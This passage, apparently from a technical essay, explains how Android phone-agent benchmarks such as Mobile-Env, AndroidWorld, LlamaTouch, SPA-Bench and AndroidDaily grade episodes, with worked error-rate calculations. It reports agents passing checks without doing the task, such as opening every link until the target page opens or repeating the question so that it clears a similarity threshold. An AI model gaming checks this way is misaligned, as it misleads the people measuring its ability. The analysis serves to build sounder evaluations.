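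A looser form of trace matching, from the AndroidArena benchmark, accepts an episode if it contains the recorded actions in the right order, even with other actions in between. It still rejects agents that complete the task in a different way, and it can pass agents that fail. For example, an agent asked to turn on airplane mode would pass even if it then turned it off again.

The builder must also decide when to check for G. A program can check the phone throughout the episode and report success as soon as it enters G, or check only after the agent has finished. The agent that turned airplane mode on and off would pass the first check and fail the second. In either case, the phone must start outside G, or an agent could pass by doing nothing.

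### Mobile-Env: watching for signals

Opening an article leaves little evidence behind once the agent moves on, so Mobile-Env watches during the episode. After each action, it looks for five kinds of signal:

| Signal | Where it comes from | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Screen text | The screenshot, read by a separate text-recognition program | A message that the article is bookmarked |
| Icon | The screenshot, read by a separate icon-recognition program | A filled-in star |
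| View hierarchy | Android's description of the screen | A text field with a certain title |
| System log | Messages that Android and its apps write as they run | A line recording that a page opened |
| Agent's reply | The text that the agent sends to the user | An answer close enough to a stored one |

Each signal *sᵢ* is true if it matches a pattern in the task's definition file and false otherwise. (Here *s* means a signal, not a state of the phone.) The file combines the signals into a single result:

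*t* = *f*(*s*₁, *s*₂, …, *sₙ*)

The function *f* is a tree of ANDs and ORs. When *t* becomes true, the platform does what the file specifies, such as giving a reward.

OR is useful when an event can show up in more than one way, or when one signal is unreliable. A signal that is too weak on its own, such as a title that appears in both the search results and the article, can be combined with another using AND.

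The tree can also enforce a sequence. A builder can make one node a prerequisite of another, so that the second can't become true until the first has been true at some point in the episode. In Zhang and colleagues' example, placing an order should count only after the agent has filled in every field of the order form.

### Checking a rain-and-alarm task

An invented task shows how the parts work together. The instruction is to see whether it will rain tomorrow and, if so, set an alarm for 6:30. The builder has fixed the forecast so that it shows rain, and defines four signals:

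- *s*₁: the screen contains the text "Tomorrow: rain"
- *s*₂: the screen shows tomorrow's forecast with a rain icon
- *s*₃: the view hierarchy contains an alarm for 6:30
- *s*₄: the switch beside that alarm is on

The forecast node is *a* = *s*₁ OR *s*₂, and the alarm node is *b* = *s*₃ AND *s*₄. The builder makes *a* a prerequisite of *b* and ends the episode with a success when *b* becomes true. A correct episode could go like this:

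| Action | Screen afterwards | Forecast seen so far? | Alarm on screen and on? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | Today's forecast, sunny | No | No | Continue |
| 2nd | Tomorrow's forecast, rain | Yes | No | Continue |
| 3rd | Clock app, with one alarm for 7:00 | Yes | No | Continue |
| 4th | Clock app, with a new alarm for 6:30 | Yes | Yes | Success |

The forecast and the alarm never appear on the same screen, so the check needs the prerequisite to record that the agent has already opened the forecast.

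If the agent sets the alarm first, the prerequisite blocks *b*. Opening the forecast then takes the alarm off the screen, so the episode fails unless the agent goes back to the clock. Failing it is reasonable, because the agent set the alarm without knowing whether it was needed. But if the instruction were simply to check the weather and set an alarm, either order would satisfy the user, and the same prerequisite would cause a false failure.

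The check also doesn't verify that the agent read the forecast. An agent that opens the weather app and then sets an alarm regardless of the forecast would pass. To detect this, the builder needs a second version of the task with a dry forecast, in which the agent should leave the alarms unchanged.

This second version is awkward for Mobile-Env. In a tree that has only AND and OR, an extra signal can never turn a true result false, so the tree can't penalise the appearance of an alarm. The builder could look for a message such as "No alarms" instead, but that message might already be on the screen before the agent acts. Inspecting the phone at the end would be simpler.

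### AndroidWorld: inspecting the phone afterwards

Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues (2025), in *AndroidWorld*, describe the best-known benchmark of this second kind. Each of its 116 task templates comes with code that prepares the phone, checks the result and cleans up. A task to send a text message works as follows:

1. The program picks a random phone number and message and inserts them into the instruction.
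2. It empties the phone's message database.
3. The agent carries out the task.
4. The program searches the database for a message with the right number and text.
5. It empties the database again.

Without the second step, the agent could pass before it started because of a matching message left from an earlier run. The same random values fill the instruction and the check, as in a WikiHow template. They come from a numbered seed, so other researchers can recreate the same task.

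The program reads the phone through the Android Debug Bridge, a developer tool that gives a computer access to files, app databases and settings. Most checks use this stored data, but a few have to read the screen:

| Task | What the check looks for |
|---|---|
| Create a calendar event | A matching event in the calendar's data |
| Save a drawing under a given name | A file with that name in the right folder |
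| Set a timer without starting it | The right time on the screen |
| Write a note and text its contents to someone | The note and the message, each worth half |

Rawles and colleagues prefer to check stored data because the app relies on it and because it is less likely than the screen to change when designers rearrange the buttons. The same code also works in many apps. For example, a program that looks for a file can check a note, a drawing or a recording. AndroidEnv instead relied on messages in the system log, which required changing the app's source code for many tasks.

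Some tasks require the agent to answer a question, such as which events the user has on a certain date. Because the program put those events on the phone, it can work out the answer by counting, adding or copying values. It also adds unrelated events that can't change the answer. Once a programmer has written this logic for an app, a language model can draft more questions, but a person must correct missing or invented fields.

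To keep the starting conditions the same, AndroidWorld uses an emulated Pixel 6 with Android 13 and fixed app versions, and sets the clock to 15:34 UTC on October 15, 2023 before every task. None of the apps requires a login, and all can keep their data on the phone. More than half of the tasks (59) are in four of the 20 apps, which are for calendars, settings, notes and recipes.

This method would suit few of the WikiHow tasks. Adding a bookmark might leave a record on the phone, but opening an author's page probably wouldn't, so the program would have to check which page was on the screen at the end.

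### LlamaTouch: comparing checks with human judgement

LlamaTouch, from 2024, records every screen while the agent attempts a task, then searches the recording for essential states, which are screens or elements that a successful agent should reach whichever route it takes. Its 496 tasks cover 57 apps.

To create a check, an annotator marks the essential elements in a recording of a person completing the task. If the task is to empty a Best Buy shopping cart, for example, the annotator marks the message that the cart is empty and text that identifies the cart page. The program looks for the same page in the agent's recording and compares the marked elements, either exactly or by similarity of meaning. If a task has several essential states, the agent must reach them in order. For 441 of the tasks, all the essential states are on a single screen.

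Mobile-Env's signal tree with prerequisites serves much the same purpose as this kind of matching, although Zhang, Zheng and colleagues list Mobile-Env among the benchmarks that lack it. Unlike Mobile-Env, LlamaTouch scores recorded episodes, so a builder can correct a faulty check and rescore old episodes without rerunning the agent.

The team ran four agents and had people judge each episode from its recording. This allows a direct comparison between LlamaTouch and both kinds of trace matching. The figures are averages across the four agents:

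| Method | Success rate reported | Agreement with people | Share of true successes recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact trace matching | 0% | 93.86% | 0% |
| Trace matching with detours allowed | 0.15% | 93.81% | 0.76% |
| LlamaTouch | 8.67% | 94.93% | 78.91% |
| People | 6.14% | – | – |

The agreement figures make trace matching look much better than it is. Exact trace matching rejected every episode, and it still agreed with people about 94% of the time because the agents failed about that often.

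LlamaTouch is clearly better, but it also makes many errors. The published percentages imply the following counts:

| | People judged a success | People judged a failure |
|---|---|---|
| LlamaTouch accepted | 96 | 75 |
| LlamaTouch rejected | 25 | 1,778 |

Of the episodes that LlamaTouch accepted, 44% were false passes. Errors distorted the success rates of some agents more than others. For AutoDroid, an agent based on GPT-4, 22 false passes and 18 false failures almost cancelled out, so the reported success rate of 14.84% was close to the true 14.02%. Auto-UI, a smaller model trained to operate phones, had nine true successes but 15 false passes, which raised its reported success rate to 4.44%, compared with a true rate of 1.82%.

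A simple formula explains the difference. If an agent's true success rate is *p*, and the check accepts a share *r* of true successes and a share *q* of failures, then

reported success rate = *pr* + (1 − *p*)*q*

For LlamaTouch, *r* is about 0.79 and *q* about 0.04. With these values, the check overstates the success rate of an agent that completes fewer than about 16% of the tasks and understates that of a better one. An agent that completed 90% would appear to complete only about 72%. The error rates might differ for today's stronger agents, whose failures are probably harder to tell from successes. Still, an unchanged check that overstated agents' abilities in 2024 could understate them now.

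### Four hard cases

The three designs make different errors when an agent behaves unexpectedly or the evidence is missing:

| Case | Mobile-Env | LlamaTouch | AndroidWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent opens every link until the target page appears | False pass | False pass | Correct, unless the agent happens to stop there |
| The agent reaches the goal but also deletes something | False pass | Usually a false pass | False pass if the check doesn't cover the deleted item |
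| The screen's view hierarchy is hidden | False failure if the check relies on it | False failure | Correct for stored data, but a false failure if the check reads the screen |
| The result exists only on a server | Either error | Either error | Avoided through the choice of apps |

An agent that opens every link can pass a WikiHow task without recognising the right article, because the platform ends the task when that article opens. This is a success by the definition of G, since the article is open, but it is misleading as evidence of the agent's ability, because outside the test nothing would have stopped the agent from clicking past the article.

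The later WikiHow agent has a back command, so this strategy is feasible. Within its 15-action limit, it can search once and open seven results, going back after each wrong one. If the target were equally likely to be any of 20 results and the agent didn't need to scroll, it would pass 35% of the time without reading a title.

Having the agent announce that it has finished, and then checking which page is open, is a better way to prevent guessing than tightening the step limit. A limit of five steps would let a guessing agent open only two results, and colleagues of the developers finished most of the tasks within five steps. But it would also fail slow agents that weren't guessing.

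An agent can reach the goal but delete something it shouldn't have along the way. Mobile-Env accepts the episode as soon as its signals match, even if the agent deleted something earlier. LlamaTouch lets annotators specify elements that must not appear, but they have to anticipate the damage. AndroidWorld can check for deleted as well as new entries in an app's database, though not every task needs or uses this. The published example code for sending a text message checks only for the right message, so an agent that sent it and then texted a stranger would also pass.

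Exact trace matching does reject such an episode, but it would reject a harmless extra tap too. A more precise rule would have two conditions:

success = (final state is in G) AND (every change is in A)

Here A is the set of changes that the user would accept. A is hard to define because a phone constantly updates its logs, temporary files and timestamps, even when the agent does nothing. If A is too narrow, these updates cause false failures, and if it is too broad, the check misses real damage.

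Zhang and colleagues say the view hierarchy may be incomplete in sensitive apps, such as messaging and banking apps. LlamaTouch can't evaluate some apps that display web pages for the same reason. Its developers consider such apps a small minority, but the blank element on WikiHow's home screen shows that the problem can also affect single pages. In Mobile-Env, the builder can use OR to add text recognition as an alternative, but it may misread words.

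AndroidWorld's database checks don't depend on the screen, but its few screen checks can fail in this way. In *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?*, Favreau, Lo and colleagues (2026) describe an example from tests of their agent, Minitap. One task is to draft a new contact without saving it, so the check has to read the form on the screen. The software Minitap used to operate the phone emptied the screen description the check relied on, so the task scored zero whatever the agent did, until the team refreshed the connection before scoring.

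The description can also be out of date. Midscene, an interface-automation project, changed its copy of AndroidWorld so that the program retries reading the word "Success!" after browser tasks.

In the WikiHow rating tasks, Mobile-Env can detect only the button press, not whether the server recorded the rating. A check that relies on the app's thank-you message gives a false pass if the message appears before the server rejects the rating, and a false failure if the server records the rating but the app shows no confirmation. LlamaTouch has this problem too, because it relies mainly on what the screen shows.

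AndroidWorld avoids the problem by leaving out apps that need an account, so it can't test an agent on a bank transfer or a food order. Even its text-message check shows only that the phone has a record of the message, not that anyone received it, although this is enough to test the agent.

### Faults in AndroidWorld's own checks

A verdict based on stored data can still be wrong, because the programmer has to specify what the data should contain. Favreau and colleagues and Zhang each tested agents on AndroidWorld in 2026 and also published a list of faults in its checks. Zhang's list is in *ScopeAct* (2026), which presents an agent of that name.

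| Task | Fault in the check | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Copy expenses from a note | The source marks each expense "Reimbursable", but the check rejects copies that include the word | Both |
| Merge several notes | The check requires a file name without an extension, but the app adds one by default | Zhang |
| Make a recording with a given name | The check adds ".m4a" to a name that already ends in it | Zhang |
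| Set the brightness to maximum (two tasks) | The check requires a value of 255, but the phone shows 100% from 249 upwards | Zhang |
| Delete recipes with a certain ingredient | For 8 of 120 possible ingredients, the check requires the agent to delete nothing, even if recipes contain the ingredient | Favreau and colleagues |
| Find the next event (two tasks) | The correct answer can be an event that has already passed | Favreau and colleagues |
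| Find the first event after a given time | For "after 3pm", the correct answer is an event at 3pm | Favreau and colleagues |
| Add up time spent on a sport | The check can count "skate boarding" and "skateboarding" as different sports | Favreau and colleagues |

Together, the lists cover about ten of the 116 templates. They have only one task in common, so neither is complete.

Some of these faults affect every run, while others depend on the random values. In the tests of Minitap's first version, no configuration solved the expense task in any of 24 runs, but agents solved the "after 3pm" task in 16 of 24, presumably because they took "after" to include the hour itself. The recipe fault affected none of the runs, because the program never drew any of the eight ingredients.

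To measure how faulty checks affected scores, Zhang ran 11 agents on 348 episodes each and counted an episode as a success if it passed either the original check or a corrected one. The corrections changed between 0 and 12 verdicts per agent, or at most 3.4 percentage points. ScopeAct gained six successes and Minitap gained 12, which reduced ScopeAct's lead from 5.2 points to 3.4. ScopeAct still ranked higher, but faults of this size could easily reverse the order of agents with closer scores.

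Favreau and colleagues estimated the problem differently, by classifying the 105 failures of a simple agent with the help of two language models. An author settled the disagreements. They attributed six failures to the check or the test environment. Counting all six as successes would raise the agent's success rate only from 41.7% to 45%.

Such faults matter more as agents improve, because they make up a larger share of the remaining failures. Agents can also adapt to them. For example, the final version of Minitap has a rule against copying words such as "Reimbursable", which only mark the entries to select. This is a sensible reading of the task, but copying the notes exactly is also reasonable, and an agent that does so will always fail the check.

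The published counts provide little evidence about false passes, because Zhang's corrections could only turn failures into successes, and Favreau and colleagues classified only failures. Developers have more reason to investigate an agent's failures than its successes. The recipe fault shows that false passes can occur, since an agent that did nothing would pass for one of the eight ingredients. A builder can look for other false passes by failing tasks on purpose, as the AppSim-Bench team did, and seeing whether the check accepts any of them.

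The code that prepares and cleans the phone can also affect the score. In AndroidWorld, some tasks erase the phone's shared storage, including the offline map that the navigation app OsmAnd needs. In Minitap's tests on cloud emulators, about 55 of 72 OsmAnd results came after such an erasure. The agent then had to download the map again or work without it, so its score partly depended on the order of the tasks.

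The test set-up can change scores much more than faulty checks are known to. In *AndroidFlux* (2026), the model Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B and the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B each completed 56 of AndroidWorld's 116 tasks on a standard emulator. In Docker, which runs software in an isolated package, the larger model completed only 27 tasks and the smaller one completed 63.

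## Grading written answers and live-app episodes

Some tasks leave nothing on the phone that a program can check. When an agent has to summarise an article, many different summaries can be good. A basket filled in a commercial shopping app is recorded on the company's servers, where a tester can't read it. For these tasks, the benchmark's builder must rely on some judgement of the text or the screenshots, and any errors in that judgement affect the success rate.

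### Comparing an answer with a stored one

Forty of the 150 WikiHow tasks end in a question that the agent answers in words. Zhang and colleagues grade the answer with SentenceTransformer, software that converts a passage into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. Passages with similar meanings should get similar lists. The usual way to compare two embeddings *a* and *b* is the cosine of the angle between them:

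similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The dot means multiplying the lists number by number and adding up the results, and |*a*| is the length of *a*. For example, the two-number lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) have a similarity of 0. An answer to a WikiHow question passes if its similarity to the reference answer is at least 0.7.

To choose this threshold, the team gave GPT-3.5 the questions and the full text it needed, then measured how similar its answers were to the reference answers. This gives an idea of how a competent answer scores when the model doesn't have to operate a phone. But a threshold also has to reject bad answers, and GPT-3.5 presumably gave few of those because it had the text. The team reports that the method works in most situations but gives no error rates.

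The main weakness is that two passages on the same subject can be similar even if they disagree. "Salt the steak before searing it" and "Salt the steak after searing it" share almost every word, so the wrong answer would probably pass. A correct answer can also fail. If the reference answer lists ingredients with quantities and preparation notes, a bare list of the same ingredients might score below 0.7.

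AgentLM-7B, a small LLaMA 2 model with extra training for agent tasks, passed some questions by repeating them. In one episode, it was asked how to cook filet mignon and answered "How To Cook Filet Mignon?" Its notes for that step contained a proper summary, beginning with salt, pepper and garlic, which it left out of its answer. Such a reply can reach the threshold because the question has enough in common with a text about cooking filet mignon.

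Zhang and colleagues found the problem by reading the models' outputs. They found one more case from the larger AgentLM-13B and corrected both models' results by hand. The corrected results show that AgentLM-7B completed none of the 40 question tasks and AgentLM-13B completed two. The published figures are therefore more reliable than the check, and anyone who runs a new agent also has to read its answers.

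A builder could catch this fault before testing any agent by calculating the similarity between each question and its reference answer. If the similarity is 0.7 or higher, an agent can pass by repeating the question. For ingredients and needed items, the builder could also compare the lists item by item instead of using embeddings. If the reference has eight ingredients and the agent names six of them plus one that doesn't belong, the agent has found 6/8 of the reference list, and 6/7 of its answer is correct. The builder can then set a minimum for each fraction.

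Free-form summaries are harder to grade. GPT-4's answer to the filet mignon question was "The perfect filet mignon requires only salt, pepper, and a bit of oil." This is on topic and may well be true, but it doesn't explain how to cook the steak. The similarity check was never run on it because a misplaced line break had already made the reply invalid.

### Reading the page or remembering it

Even a perfect check of an answer can't show how the agent got it. WikiHow is public, and Zhang and colleagues suppose that developers favour it as training text. A model trained on the article may answer without reading the page on the phone. The task then tests memory rather than the intended skills of finding an article, scrolling through it and picking out the relevant part.

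The team replies that the tasks look very different from training text. The agent receives simplified HTML or screenshots and has to choose actions, which is not how models are trained on WikiHow articles. This is a good argument for the 110 tasks without a question, since an agent that has memorized an article still has to work out which numbered element to click. It is much weaker for the questions, because a model that already knows the answer doesn't need the page, whatever its format.

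Zhang and colleagues concede this and say that they have no efficient way to detect answers from memory. The best result on these tasks in 2024 was 30%, from GPT-3.5 with four worked examples, so memory can account for at most 12 passes out of 40. If a newer model passed 36, memory could account for up to 36.

The simplest control is to ask the agent the same questions without the phone. Suppose it answers 24 of the 40 questions correctly with the phone, 16 without it, and 14 both ways. Of the 24 questions it missed without the phone, it answered 10 correctly with it. Its success rate on questions that required reading is therefore 42%, compared with 60% overall.

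This control is easy to run, but it is too strict in one respect, because an agent that already knows an answer may still have found and read the page. It also doesn't distinguish memory of WikiHow from common sense, since many people could list the steps for boiling an egg without having seen the article.

Altering the articles is a better control, and is easy to do in the snapshot. If a recipe calls for thyme, the builder can change it to tarragon in the stored page and in the reference answer. An agent that reads the page will then say tarragon, while one that relies on memory will say thyme. The change has to be plausible, or a careful agent may treat it as a mistake and correct it.

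This test would not work with the 0.7 threshold, though, because two long ingredient lists that differ in one herb are almost identical in meaning, and both answers would pass. The builder would have to check for the altered word itself. AndroidWorld avoids the problem by asking about random calendar entries that its own program has just put on the phone.

### SPA-Bench: keywords, then a model judge

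Most of the checks on phone state from the previous section are unavailable in live commercial apps. *SPA-BENCH* (Chen, Yuen and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 agents, mainly in such apps. Its 340 tasks cover 68 apps, 58 of them third-party, and are split evenly between English and Chinese. Three hundred of the tasks use a single app and come in sets of three that build on each other. In the food-delivery app Deliveroo, for example, the agent must find McDonald's, then search for fries there, then put one small and two medium portions in the basket.

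The agent's own report is poor evidence of success. On the English single-app tasks, the benchmark rejected about a quarter of the episodes that M3A, the best agent, declared complete. For AutoDroid, it rejected about half.

For single-app tasks, the benchmark uses two checks in sequence. An annotator lists a few words that must be on the screen at the end of a successful episode. A text-recognition program searches the agent's screenshots for these words, starting with the last screenshot, and the episode fails if no screenshot contains them all. If one does, GPT-4o judges whether the agent succeeded, based on the task, the screenshots and the agent's actions.

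The first check is mainly meant to save money by removing hopeless episodes before the team pays for a model to read them. It is too weak to decide much on its own. For the task of turning on Android's notification history, it searches for the words "notification" and "history", which are on the screen whether the switch is on or off.

The 40 tasks that span several apps have no keywords. A model divides each task into one subtask per app, and a person reviews the division. A model then splits the agent's episode into matching segments, and the judge checks the subtasks in order, stopping if one fails. The judge also carries information from one subtask to the next, such as a company name that the agent finds on LinkedIn and must write in a note. An agent that moves back and forth between apps unexpectedly could fail when its episode is split, even if it did everything the user wanted.

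Chen and colleagues compared these verdicts with people's and report the result as an F1 score:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of successes that the benchmark accepted, FP the number of false passes, and FN the number of false failures. F1 was 0.926 for English single-app tasks, 0.884 for Chinese single-app tasks and 0.845 for tasks that use several apps. For every 100 successes it accepted, the benchmark therefore made about 16, 26 and 37 errors (FP + FN), respectively.

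F1 ignores correctly rejected failures, so a check can't score well just because most agents fail, as exact trace matching did in the LlamaTouch comparison. However, F1 counts false passes and false failures together, so F1 alone doesn't show whether the success rates are too high or too low.

M3A completed 64% of the English single-app tasks, 44.7% of the Chinese ones and 15% of the tasks with several apps. All seven leading agents ran on GPT-4o, which also judged them. If GPT-4o mistakes one menu option for another while operating the phone, it may make the same mistake when judging the screenshots. Such shared mistakes are unlikely to explain why these agents scored higher than the four built on specially trained models, none of which completed more than about 5% of any group of tasks. They would matter more in a close comparison between a GPT-4o agent and one running on a rival model.

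### AndroidDaily: judging against written guidelines

SPA-Bench gives its judge little more than the instruction, which is enough when the instruction is precise. *AndroidDaily* (Sui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also includes requests as vague as "play something funny". Its 350 tasks cover 94 closed-source apps in areas such as transport, shopping and video. The agents work on real phones with prepared accounts, while a person watches for interruptions and can stop an episode that is about to cross a boundary.

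Each task has a three-part guideline. The first part lists what the agent must do, whatever route it takes. The second sets standards for anything it produces, such as a recommendation. The third lists what it must not do. For example, if the user asked only to see the final price, an agent that pays fails the task.

The model judge, GRADE, first goes through the episode step by step and keeps notes on actions, confirmed facts and obstacles. It does this because some evidence, such as a price comparison, may be on the screen for only one step. It then checks its notes against each part of the guideline and combines the results by fixed rules. For instance, an unresolved obstacle can fail an episode that otherwise meets the requirements.

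The best of the 12 agents, Gemini 3 Flash, had a success rate of 62.0%. Gemini 3 Pro followed with 58.6%, and the best model trained specifically to operate screens, UI-TARS-1.5, reached 42.3%. Sui and colleagues report that GRADE's judgments match people's 87.37% of the time.

### From 87.37% agreement to a success rate

GRADE also produces a diagnosis of individual steps, so the agreement could in principle refer to steps. It refers to whole episodes. People reviewed 879 episodes from all the agents in three rounds, and GRADE's final verdicts compare with theirs as follows:

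| | People judged a success | People judged a failure |
|---|---|---|
| GRADE accepted | 188 | 86 |
| GRADE rejected | 25 | 580 |

The two agree on 188 + 580 = 768 episodes, which is 87.37% of 879.

The agreement figure alone would leave the true success rate of the best agent very uncertain, because it doesn't reveal the direction of the errors. The formula from the LlamaTouch comparison can be turned around to give the true rate *p*:

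*p* = (reported success rate − *q*) / (*r* − *q*)

As before, *r* is the share of true successes that the judge accepts and *q* is the share of failures that it accepts. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this correction, which dates from 1978 and also applies to imperfect medical tests. For a reported 62.0%, it gives these results:

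| Assumption about GRADE's errors | True success rate |
|---|---|
| Every error is a false pass | 49% |
| Every error is a false failure | 75% |
| GRADE misjudges successes and failures equally often | 66% |
| GRADE errs at the rates found in the 879 episodes | 65% |

The first two rows subtract or add the 12.63% of episodes on which GRADE and people disagree. The third uses *r* = 0.8737 and *q* = 0.1263. The last uses the published counts, which give *r* = 188/213, or 88.3%, and *q* = 86/666, or 12.9%.

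GRADE is thus about equally likely to misjudge a success and a failure, but it made more than three times as many false passes as false failures because about three-quarters of the reviewed episodes were failures. Across all 879 episodes, it reported a success rate of 31.2% when the true rate was 24.2%. With these error rates, GRADE overstates the success rate of any agent that truly completes less than about 52% of the tasks and understates it for any agent that completes more.

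It also understates the differences between agents. The correction raises Gemini 3 Flash to 65% and lowers UI-TARS-1.5 to 39%, which widens the gap between them from about 20 points to 26. The agents' ranking stays the same as long as the same error rates apply to all of them.

Lee and colleagues also give a confidence interval that accounts for the limited number of tasks and human reviews. For Gemini 3 Flash, the interval is about 58% to 73%. With a perfect judge, the margin of error for 350 tasks would be about five points, but uncertainty about the judge raises it to about eight.

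### Which judge, and for which agent

The correction works even if the share of successes differs between the test and the reviewed sample, but it requires *r* and *q* to stay the same, and they probably vary between agents. The weakest agent, MAI-UI-8B, had a reported success rate of 9.7%, which the formula corrects to about −4%. Chance may have contributed, but the more likely explanation is that the agent's failures were more obvious than average, so GRADE accepted fewer of them.

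The score of the best agent, Gemini 3 Flash, could instead be too high, because its failures may be narrow ones that a judge easily misses, such as choosing the wrong size of the right product. GRADE accepted 12.9% of failures across all agents. If it accepted more than about 19% of Gemini 3 Flash's failures, the reported 62.0% would be too high. The published counts pool all the agents, so they don't show whether it did.

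The choice of judge has a larger effect. Sui and colleagues ran the same procedure with five models on the same 879 episodes:

| Judge model | Agreement with people | False passes | False failures | Success rate reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87.37% | 86 | 25 | 31.2% |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 84.19% | 121 | 18 | 35.9% |
| Seed 1.8 | 83.73% | 105 | 38 | 31.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.55% | 151 | 20 | 39.1% |
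| GPT-4o | 65.64% | 279 | 23 | 53.4% |
| People | – | – | – | 24.2% |

All five models graded most of the true successes correctly. They differed mainly in how many failures they marked as successes, usually because they missed a small error such as a wrong item or an ignored condition. Replacing Gemini 3 Pro with GPT-4o as the grader would have raised the reported success rate by 22 points with no change in the agents' actions.

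GPT-4o's F1 score as a judge works out at 0.56 here, far below its results in SPA-Bench, where the instructions are more precise and the judging procedure is different. A judge's performance on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence of its reliability on another.

The standard judge, Gemini 3 Pro, is also one of the tested agents, and the top-scoring agent belongs to the same model family. The comparison of five judges shows which one agrees best with people overall, but not whether Gemini 3 Pro is more lenient when it grades Gemini agents. The researchers would need to report false passes separately for each pair of judge and agent to test that.

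People also find some episodes hard to grade. Five people without special expertise graded 100 episodes chosen because their outcomes were hard to see. Without the guideline, each person matched the expert verdict on only 49 to 60 episodes. With it, each matched on 56 to 67. The guideline was designed for GRADE but hardly helped it on these episodes. GRADE matched the expert verdict on 73 with the guideline and 72 without it.

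The five people often made the same mistakes. Without the guideline, two of them gave the same verdict on 82 of the 100 episodes but matched the experts on only 57 and 49, presumably because they had overlooked the same details. A majority vote among casual reviewers would repeat such errors, and a careful judge scored against their verdicts would look unreliable.

If a guideline omits something the user would care about, GRADE and the experts may both pass an episode that should fail, and the shared mistake will count as agreement. Outsiders can't easily look for such cases because the team releases the tasks, guidelines and code but not the recorded episodes.

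More human review of the leading agents would remove much of the uncertainty. The 12 agents produced about 4,200 episodes, and people reviewed about a fifth of them, spread across all the agents. With the same number of reviews, reviewers could have checked all 700 episodes from the top two agents and used the remaining 179 reviews to estimate GRADE's errors on the rest.

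## From episodes to a score

Once every episode has a verdict, the builder has to combine the verdicts into a number. The usual choice is the success rate. If *yᵢ* is 1 when the agent completes task *i* and 0 when it fails, then over *n* tasks

success rate = (*y*₁ + *y*₂ + … + *yₙ*) / *n*

Mobile-Env also gives rewards during an episode, so Zhang and colleagues report a second number. If *rᵢ* is the total reward the agent earns on task *i*, then

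average reward = (*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *rₙ*) / *n*

The two can rank agents differently. Take an invented set of ten tasks with three stages each, where each stage is worth one point:

| | Tasks completed | Stages completed in each failed task | Success rate | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 4 | 0 | 40% | 1.2 |
| Agent B | 2 | 2 | 20% | 2.2 |

Agent A would satisfy more users, because a half-finished task is often worth nothing to them. Agent B gets further on average, and a developer who fixed its trouble with the last stage could get it to complete eight more tasks.

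The same thing happened in the real results. Putting GPT-3.5's worked examples in a single message lowered its success rate on the WikiHow tasks but slightly raised its average reward, from 1.79 to 1.81. On the open-world tasks, GPT-4 had the higher success rate, but LLaMA-3-70B had the higher average reward, 1.11 versus 1.09.

Average reward is also harder to interpret, because it depends on how the builder distributes the points. WikiHow's question tasks have two stages. If each stage were worth one point, no agent could average more than 2, but LLaMA-3-70B averaged 2.02 while failing 65% of the tasks. The task files must therefore also give points for something else, presumably for opening the right article. A reader who doesn't know the maximum reward can't tell how good 2.02 is, whereas the maximum success rate is always 100%.

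### AndroidLab's extra measures

The developers of AndroidLab, a benchmark of 138 tasks from 2024, report three further measures alongside the success rate:

- The sub-goal success rate is the share of intermediate goals that the agent reaches. It gives partial credit, as average reward does, but on a fixed scale.
- The reversed redundancy ratio compares the number of steps a person needed with the number the agent took, on tasks the agent completed. If a person needed five steps and the agent took ten, the ratio is 50%.
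- The reasonable operation ratio is the share of actions that change the screen.

The last two metrics can make a poor agent look good. An agent that completes only a few easy tasks may have a better redundancy ratio than one that also completes hard tasks with many extra steps, because the ratio excludes failed tasks. An agent that keeps opening the wrong pages has all its actions counted as "reasonable", because each one changes the screen.

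They are more useful for finding out why an agent failed. In the episode about addressing a letter to England, ChatGPT spent the last nine of its 15 steps clicking the same link. If none of those clicks changed the screen, its reasonable operation ratio was 6/15, or 40%, and a developer could spot the problem from that figure without reading the record.

### The WikiHow results of June 2024

The models in this table are long out of date, but the results show how a test's design affects its scores. All figures except the average reward are success rates in percent.

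| Model | Average reward | All 150 tasks | Cross-page (59) | In-page (51) | Questions (40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-70B | 2.10 | 47.33 | 49.15 | 54.90 | 35.00 |
| GPT-4 | 2.01 | 43.33 | 61.02 | 50.98 | 7.50 |
| Claude-3-Opus | 1.94 | 40.67 | 37.29 | 54.90 | 27.50 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.79 | 37.33 | 38.98 | 49.02 | 20.00 |
| GPT-3.5-instruct | 1.76 | 36.67 | 44.07 | 35.29 | 27.50 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 1.74 | 30.67 | 35.59 | 23.53 | 32.50 |
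| AgentLM-70B | 1.71 | 30.00 | 44.07 | 19.61 | 22.50 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 1.49 | 20.00 | 30.51 | 7.84 | 20.00 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 1.08 | 11.33 | 27.12 | 0.00 | 2.50 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.65 | 4.00 | 10.17 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

No model completed half the tasks. LLaMA-3-70B came first overall. GPT-4 scored 12 points higher than it on cross-page tasks but lower on the questions, where GPT-4 also did worse than LLaMA-3-8B, a far smaller model.

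Models that worked from screenshots did much worse. On 40 of the tasks, GPT-4V completed 10% when the harness drew numbered marks on the buttons and about 3% when the model had to give coordinates. The difference is only about three tasks, but it fits the team's observation that GPT-4V often planned the right action and then tapped the wrong place.

### How the step limit affects the score

The limit of 15 steps looks generous, since the colleagues who tried the tasks finished most of them within five steps, but it is tight for the 16 rating tasks, which nearly all the models failed.

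Searching, opening the article and pressing the rating button take three steps, which leaves 12 for scrolling to the bottom of the page. Each scroll swipes across 60% of the screen's height, so 12 scrolls cover about seven screen heights, or more if the page keeps gliding after the simulated finger lifts. On a longer article, even an agent that made no mistakes would run out of steps unless it used the shortcut through the reference list.

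The step limit probably explains only part of the failures. Many agents stopped scrolling early and clicked on something else, so more steps would not have helped them much. But the published score doesn't distinguish these agents from ones that ran out of steps.

The rating tasks also hide how well the best models handled the other in-page tasks. Claude-3-Opus and LLaMA-3-70B each completed 28 of the 51 in-page tasks. If both failed all 16 rating tasks, each completed 28 of the other 35, or 80%.

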